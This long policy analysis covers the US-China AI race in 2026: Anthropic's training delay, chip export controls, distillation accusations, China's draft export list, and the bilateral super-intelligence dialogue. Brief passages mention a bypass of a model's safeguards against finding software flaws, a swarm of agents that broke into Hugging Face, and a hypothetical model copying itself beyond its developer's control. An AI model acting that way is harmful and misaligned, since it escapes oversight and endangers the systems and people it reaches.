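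Qian doubts that any lead over China would be large enough for the United States to slow down. When people in Washington told her that the country needed a bigger lead first, she asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that Americans keep finding new reasons to fear China even though Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones. Some cite China's electricity supply, which is about twice that of the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and AI developers can do little with the rest if they lack advanced chips. Others cite scientists returning to China from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

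Her account may be too psychological, since a government planning for a decisive military technology has good reason to want a margin for error. But it identifies a real weakness in Amodei's condition. He says the United States may slow down by as much as its lead, but not how large the lead must be before it should start. An official who is never satisfied with the lead could therefore agree with the whole essay and never slow development.

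### The training delay of November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic planned to use the delay, which would last at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

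Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work may continue. Amodei asked Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. His other legislative proposals were compulsory risk assessments, independent tests and audits, evaluators inside companies, and powers for regulators to block models whose safeguards do not match their abilities (La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

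Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. But the delay was at one company, Anthropic, rather than across the United States. Google had released four models in the Gemini 4 series since mid-October, the last on 18 November. The delay was therefore most likely to benefit other American companies, which are largely left out when AI is framed as a race with China. Amodei's legal waiting period would reduce this competitive disadvantage because it would bind all the American companies.

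The delay probably holds back dangerous AI capabilities less than its length suggests. Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Another company could also reach the same capabilities first.

A delay can still be worthwhile because of the work people do during it. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers at the company had already moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were moving. The company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. These are among the clearest examples of safety investment in either country in 2026, because people left other work to do safety work.

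Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides when its own precautions are good enough. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, before selling its shares, so the announcement was not entirely new. Tech Trenches still believes something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The evaluators Amodei proposed could settle such questions if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

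Some of the spending also has an ambiguous purpose. Protecting a model from theft makes everyone safer by keeping it from criminals, but it also keeps it from Chinese competitors, which preserves the company's lead. Chinese officials combine such purposes under the word *anquan*, and Anthropic's announcement also combined them.

### Regulation and testing in the United States

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the American policy of giving up safety rules for speed and planning to deal with the dangers after winning the race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

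Abiri argues that leads do not last, citing the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. These figures exaggerate the change because the best models were already close to the maximum score, where gaps necessarily shrink. The estimates from late 2026 still put China about half a year behind. The United States has therefore kept its overall lead, but each particular ability has remained exclusive to it for only months. This undermines a plan to win first and regulate later, unless something decisive happens within those months.

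Abiri is less convincing on whether safety rules slow developers down. He draws an analogy with environmental standards, which he thinks helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But some precautions clearly do slow developers. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Claude Mythos (Tech Trenches). A better argument for regulation is that a rule binding every American developer leaves their positions relative to one another unchanged.

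There is good evidence that race framing has affected American rules. In January 2025, Trump canceled President Biden's executive order on AI and gave as one reason that its requirements threatened "American technological leadership". In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but Congress did not enact it. Trump and many Republicans dislike regulation in general and might have done the same without a Chinese rival, but the rivalry gave them an argument that persuaded members of both parties.

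Abiri finds a milder version of the same policy in Beijing. When Chinese regulators completed their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its demand for truthful output, but kept the rules on political content. Abiri concedes that outsiders have to guess at the motives because Beijing deliberates in secret. If he is right, both governments gave up some safeguards for speed, but Beijing kept those that protect the Party.

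The American government also weakened its AI expertise in 2025. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a cost-cutting drive early that year targeted all federal employees on probation, including most of the government's AI specialists. The head of the AI Safety Institute left at about the same time. The cuts extended far beyond AI, so race framing does not explain them, but they suggest that officials who called AI vital to national security did not always act as if they believed it.

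The institute still operates, now under the name CAISI, and tests both American and Chinese models. ChinaTalk mentions $10 million for CAISI, apparently its budget. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, more than 8,000 times as much. CAISI does not need to match the funding of the companies it tests, but it has to compete with them for engineers and computing power, so it will probably depend on their cooperation for any demanding test.

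### The argument that a lead buys time

Others besides Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that a lead leaves room for safety work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States extend its lead over China to gain time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. It also recommends more expertise in government, better defenses against accidents, and technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. If AI research becomes dangerously automated, it recommends that governments encourage companies to shift resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer.

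The racing model supports the central claim because the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead (Δ). In a real example, Anthropic held Mythos back while it was ahead, and it might not have done so if another company had already been selling something equivalent. A follower that catches up by ignoring safety would also gain influence over everyone else's standards.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and co-authors, argues that the United States is unlikely to spend its lead on safety. It says that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. Racing also does harm before anyone wins. It draws money and researchers away from safety, encourages secrecy, and makes joint research with the other country harder. Even if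 most developers are careful, the least cautious one may decide the outcome.

Anthropic itself gives reasons for doubt. The company has said that "you can't do safety from second place", and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts how the policy advocate Nathan Calvin challenged it on this and other points. Calvin also noted that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops an earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. In the second pacing essay, however, Amodei concedes that a company can set an example for others from second place, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If so, Anthropic has less need to stay ahead of its American rivals than its slogan suggests.

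Security framing can also help secure funding for tests. The China researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Companies have mostly used this to ask for fewer rules, but an official could use it to ask for a larger testing budget. CAISI's work on the hacking abilities of Chinese models is easy to defend on national security grounds, and the same specialists and test networks can then examine American models. It is less certain that officials would delay an American model that did badly, since a politician who thinks every month counts will not want a delay of several months.

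## Export controls and access limits on both sides

A government that believes it leads by months can try to extend that lead by keeping chips, models or know-how from its rival. Export controls are legally binding, unlike a speech by Scott Bessent or an article by Chen Yixin, and companies risk penalties if they ship a controlled product without a license. The United States has controlled advanced AI chips since 2022 and briefly controlled a model in June 2026. China proposed controls on its own AI technology in October 2026.

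### Chips and the gap left by renting

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. It later said the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In October 2023, BIS began judging chips by performance density (computing power relative to size) instead of by how fast they exchange data with each other. It also restricted more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

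By 2026, suppliers needed a license to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in foreign data centers. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was already a top customer of several American cloud companies. Malaysia alone had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the new capacity served Chinese companies.

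The Biden administration responded that month with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of very powerful models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the gap remained for another year and a half.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers rather than sort them by nationality.

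Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. The demonstration the company saw had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended putting national security first and wrote that some things were "more important than revenue cycles", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

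The order is weak evidence that Washington saw AI as a race with China, because it applied equally to a British engineer and a Chinese spy, and the stated concern was misuse. The government had also blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year in a dispute over military uses of its models, which may have made officials less patient with the company. Washington later reversed the order, which protected very little if Anthropic was right about the demonstration.

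### The distillation accusations

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI of developing Kimi K3 partly by distillation, using answers from Anthropic's Fable as training material. Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source, because the two models came out little more than a month apart. Anthropic had also switched Fable off for part of that time. Fable's answers could still have helped in the last stage of training, when developers refine a model that already has its basic abilities. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation.

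On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and of using resellers and proxies to conceal it. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. They describe the result as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership".

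China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, had already called the July accusation "a typical form of AI hegemonism". It argued that Chinese models had come out close behind American ones and led in some abilities, and that American companies distill Chinese models too. After the September advisory, it accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and threatened countermeasures, but said it was still willing to discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

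The ministry's point about release dates is weak, because a company that learns from American models could well release its own soon afterward. Its accusation of double standards is partly fair, but Chinese developers publish open models for others to use, while the American companies forbid the practices the agencies describe.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents supports the basic accusation. It found that Chinese researchers and companies routinely train smaller models on answers from American models, and that Beijing encourages this practice, called distillation, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese strategy is harder to support because, as the same report notes, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove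 the need for chips.

Bessent threatened to put offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not done so as of mid-October. The AI companies acted sooner. Anthropic, for example, made its model's reasoning harder to extract by restricting users' ability to edit a conversation's history.

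### The rule of 16 November

BIS finally addressed the renting of US AI chips through remote access in a rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the agency wanted to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. Bessent had complained about delays at Commerce the week before.

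Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a restricted company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," about as much as 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data center's operator will not disclose who owns its customers, the supplier cannot claim it did not know the chips would serve a restricted company.

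Under the threshold, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough to train a competitive flagship model in reasonable time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so 750 chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. By this rough estimate, training one on 750 chips would take a little over two years. The company could rent more chips at an unconnected site, but the rule counts sites together once they share a workload.

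The rule also requires licenses for nearly all shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. US-headquartered recipients are exempt but must report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licenses, except for transactions among preapproved companies.

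The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center needs a license if it later starts providing restricted access. Operators already providing such access have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, and BIS will consider each application individually. How much computing power Chinese companies lose will depend heavily on those decisions.

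### China's draft list of 16 October

A month before the American rule, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban some exports and require a license for others (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, models trained on China's most sensitive data, and capable agents built for defense, government or critical infrastructure. The licensed technologies include tools that find software flaws, detectors of synthetic media, some chip designs, and methods for running more than 10,000 AI chips together. They also include translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages, presumably because it could help foreigners monitor or communicate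 with minorities in China.

Developers would need a license to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or safety.

No released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, and only four had met the second, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The third could cover far more models because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. Read literally, it would also restrict a model with modest capabilities if it ranked among the ten safest.

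The exemptions are generous. Foreigners may keep using a restricted Chinese model online, through an app, or as a lightweight version on their own devices, but installing a restricted model on someone else's servers abroad would count as an export. The controls do not cover technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and new open-source releases qualify for automatic licenses. The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) quotes the consultant Leonhard Xu, who stresses that a control is usually not a ban.

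One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register with the commerce ministry first, even for exports already under way. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology to foreigners, or let a foreign company take control of it. ChinaTalk links the last condition to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review forced the reversal of that sale, and officials could now use export controls to stop a similar one.

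Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The news came from a state broadcaster's account, which had an interest in calming the industry, but it fits the ministry's promise of quick approval. The final list and the exact scope of the registration requirement were still undecided in late November.

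### Travel and foreign tools

China's limits on travel by AI staff are harder to document than its export rules. Reuters reported that the authorities had advised AI leaders to avoid the United States. The advice apparently wasn't published, so outsiders can't tell how many people it covers or what happens to those who ignore it.

Limits on foreign AI tools in China are mostly indirect. Foreign companies can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without going through the CAC's filing process, and the Ministry of State Security discourages people from entering sensitive material into foreign products. American companies also block users in China, so some people use the proxies described in the September advisory to get around the blocks. Zhou describes American procurement bans on Chinese models but no general ban on using them.

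### The two sets of reasons

The commerce ministry said the malicious-code tools on its list could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity", according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. BIS said it wanted to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

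| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Chips, and since November large-scale renting of them | Its own models, tools and designs |
| Against whom | Companies from China, Macau and other listed countries | Everyone abroad; "not aimed at" any country |
| Its own companies abroad | US-headquartered companies exempt from the licenses for five countries | Automatic licenses for Chinese-run data centers |
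| Charge against the other side | "Industrial-scale" theft | "Computing power monopoly" |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and then in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. China proposed the same threshold in October 2026. Its commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice, which for this threshold was largely American. A month after China's proposal, the United States formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

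Chen complained in September that "relevant countries" hold others back in the name of national security. A month later, his own government used national security to justify export controls. The ministry calls the revision routine and says that it targets no country, according to ITHome's full text of its answers. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, sees it as a new tool that gives Beijing more control over how much is exported and where, and she expects an American response. Her reading has a precedent in 2020, when China added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration tried to force a sale of TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

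The reasons differ in one respect, which is that Chinese officials said their controls would help keep AI "under human control", while the American chip rules govern who gets computing power. The Chinese list is still not a safety policy, because although malicious code and flaw-finding are real dangers, the controls on memory chips and computing clusters mainly protect Chinese industry. The American order of June, though flawed, was closer to the Chinese concern about misuse than the chip rules are.

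### Do the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that US chip curbs slow Chinese AI development comes from two Chinese companies. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Both accounts come from unnamed people quoted in a Reuters report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

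So far, however, the private measures may have mattered more than the government's. One of the sources attributed Z.ai's delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This also supports the American accusation, since a company that did not depend on answers from American models would have lost little when those answers became harder to get. The chip rule was only a week old at the time, and its effects on Moonshot and on Z.ai, which might have to wait until 2027, were still forecasts.

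In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the distillation safeguards to hurt Chinese companies first, because they affect updates to existing models. He expects the limits on renting overseas computing power to hurt more later, when companies need huge amounts of it to train new flagship models. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba are the most exposed because they rely more on Nvidia chips abroad.

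The older controls have a mixed record. After four years of them, Chinese models were still only about half a year behind. Those years did not test the full policy, because renting and distillation were available throughout, though critics can reasonably call the result a failure. Chip shortages have limited the size of Chinese training runs, since none of the released models had reached 10²⁶ operations. Z.ai has found a partial way around the shortage. Its GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters, and the company said a new design let the model match others about three or four times as large.

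### Do they push China toward self-reliance?

Chan and Triolo also make the best case for this answer. Chan expects the gap with the United States to widen in the near term, but the shift to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign controls. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can stay reliable through a long training run.

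Xi was promoting self-reliance well before November 2026, so the controls did not create that policy. They probably affect companies' behavior more than government policy. A developer that could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia had little reason to struggle with less mature Chinese hardware, whatever officials wanted. If it can't rent them, Huawei gains a customer and an engineering partner.

A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be the clearest evidence, as Chan suggests. Trump has suggested Nvidia could be allowed to sell its Blackwell chips in China in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The offer will be worth much less to China if Huawei's systems work by then. Otherwise, the controls will have held back China's largest models for several years.

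### Do they cut off exchange on safety?

Export controls and access limits have not stopped official talks. American and Chinese regulators discussed distillation in Chengdu in July, and Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft but made no firm commitment. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after BIS released its chip rule.

The effect on researchers is less clear. China's draft restricts some tools that both countries could use to protect themselves. A Chinese laboratory would need a license to share a detector that catches synthetic media with 98 percent accuracy, even though deepfakes are the first danger on Chen's list. The restriction has a security reason, because forgers who obtain a detector can adjust their fakes until they evade it. Researchers may still publish papers, and joint projects that use foreign resources qualify for automatic licenses. But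 exporters must judge whether a technology is on the draft's list, and a cautious university might not share it at all.

On the American side, the June order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using its strongest models, presumably including some who worked on making those models safer. The measures against distillation may also hinder safety work. Outside researchers sometimes edit a conversation to see how a model reacts, and a company that blocks such editing to prevent copying will have to give them separate access.

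Controls can also affect the time and computing power available for testing. A developer that is short of chips has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one. China's draft rules could reduce the time for testing, because they exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final, although automatic licenses for open-source releases should weaken that incentive.

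## The Shanghai conference and the US-China AI dialogue

While China and the United States were tightening their controls on technology, Chinese leaders were offering to work with other countries on AI. They promote this offer mainly at the World AI Conference, which Shanghai hosts every year. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. China also has AI partnerships with 28 countries. In July 2026, Xi Jinping objected to stretching the concept of national security and called for AI to remain under human control.

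### China's multilateral offer

The Foreign Ministry repeated the message on 16 November, when a reporter asked about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI is the common wealth of humanity, and that governments should not divide it along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported.

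The Ministry of State Security talks about AI very differently, mostly as a weapon in foreign hands. This is partly because the ministry is warning Chinese citizens about spies, while diplomats are addressing governments whose support China wants. Even the minister, Chen Yixin, called AI an "international public good". But China does draw ideological lines at home, where a chatbot must by law be tested on "core socialist values" before its public release. A government considering joining a Chinese-led organization would have reason to ask whether the organization's rules would protect that system too.

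China wants the United Nations at the center of AI governance, and the United States does not. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun called the same dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and called for a central UN role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two governments therefore began their talks with opposite ideas of where the talks should lead. They can hold a first exchange of views without resolving this disagreement, but they would have to resolve it to write rules for other countries.

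### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. According to Radio China's account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the two sides had a thorough and constructive exchange on technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The American side also called the talks constructive and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The two governments held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

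In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. It also leaves room for AI to heavily influence the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack is formally in control, even if there is no time to check the warning.

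Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) pointed out in *Foreign Policy* that the two countries had gone two years without a formal AI dialogue while accidents involving frontier systems became more common. Xiao argued that sustained talks could build technical confidence and keep AI competition from causing a crisis, though they would not end the rivalry.

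Experts from both countries kept meeting unofficially in the meantime. In November 2025, more than 30 of them met in Dubai to sort AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They worked through specific scenarios to find out what each side means by "loss of control". This was useful because *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", is easily mistranslated, but none of the participants could make commitments on behalf of a government.

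### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

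Guo confirmed the agreement on 19 May but gave it a different purpose. He said "two leading AI powers" should promote the technology's development and improve its governance for the sake of human civilization (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xinhua's short report doesn't mention nonstate actors.

China was also keener than the United States to publicize the talks. It announced them as an outcome of the summit when Washington had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The China scholar Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and concluded that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine of stability (Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*). An AI dialogue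 suits that doctrine whatever the officials discuss, because holding one recognizes China as one of two leading powers. Trump had less to gain from publicity, since some of his supporters see AI talks with China as a concession.

CSIS also notes that Trump said he raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi responded by bringing up American cyberattacks. Both leaders found it easier to talk about terrorists and criminals.

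### Washington, September 2026

The first session took place four months later, during the eighth round of trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry announced it the next day in a single sentence, after a longer passage on tariffs, trade and investment (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 28 September the ministry added that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, had agreed to establish the AI dialogue under the same arrangement, and that the first session had covered AI's risks and benefits (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). According to Stan, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

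Xi visited the White House on 24 September and said that competition between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser, according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). This is Xi's most direct answer to American race rhetoric, and he accepts the word "race" while denying that anyone has to lose. But such a race is most attractive to the country that is behind, and an American official who believes that a lead in AI means security would find little to welcome in it.

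The White House published the results late the following night, in its September *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to the AI passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing did not comment immediately, but its commerce ministry confirmed both points three days later. These are the firmest results of the whole process, because both governments announced them in their own words and the two versions match.

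The American and Chinese accounts use different names for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump says he prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". American officials now use it for all kinds of AI, but Chinese officials have not adopted it. The commerce ministry and Guo both referred to AI on 28 September, Guo according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report, and Xinhua still did so after the leaders' November meeting.

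Translation may explain some of this. The ordinary Chinese term, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), means "man-made intelligence" and doesn't suggest that the intelligence is fake. The literal equivalent of Trump's term, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), refers to a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so a Chinese regulator could hardly use it for a customer service chatbot. Xi may have agreed out of politeness, or only to the wording of English texts, or the White House may have overstated what he said. The difference in terms could cause trouble in an emergency, because an "SI incident" might mean any serious AI accident or only one that involves a superhuman system. The Chinese phrase, "AI-related incidents", is the safer basis for a warning line.

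### What the incident channel still needs

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. These questions were still unanswered two months later. Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

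The Cold War precedent was much more specific. When Washington and Moscow agreed on their direct link in 1963, they attached an annex on the equipment and cable routes. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, so officials on both sides knew which events required a call.

This is harder with AI. Suppose a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face in July starts spreading through computers in both countries. The American company running the agents has to notice and then tell its government. Officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough for an alert. If the standard is a threat to national security, they may wait until they are sure, and by then the agents may have been spreading for days.

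The warning then has to reach Chinese engineers who can block the agents, not just a vice premier's office. To be useful, it must specify which software flaws the agents exploit and which machines they control. But Chinese hackers could use the same information against American companies that have not yet fixed the flaws. The Chinese side also has to judge whether the warning is honest or a cover for a deliberate attack. The two governments would need to settle separately how serious an incident must be to require a warning, who should receive it and what it should contain, preferably before the first emergency.

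An AI alert also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts have improved since then. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defense officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November 2026, and that another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, though disagreement within the American administration has slowed it. Their experience would be useful for AI alerts, but there is no sign that the military talks are connected to the work on AI.

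Negotiators could draw on existing work to set the threshold. China's AI Safety Governance Framework already has five levels of risk, and the experts in Dubai worked on their own tiers. The governments could begin with a few unmistakable cases, such as a model that copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, and add harder ones later.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans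 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese account mentions no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). No written statement from the talks includes the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

In the same interview, Bessent also described the requirement for human involvement in two ways. He said that humans should take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would rule out a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, while the second would let a drone choose its own targets once a general had approved the campaign. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, the United States probably means something closer to the second,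 because Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

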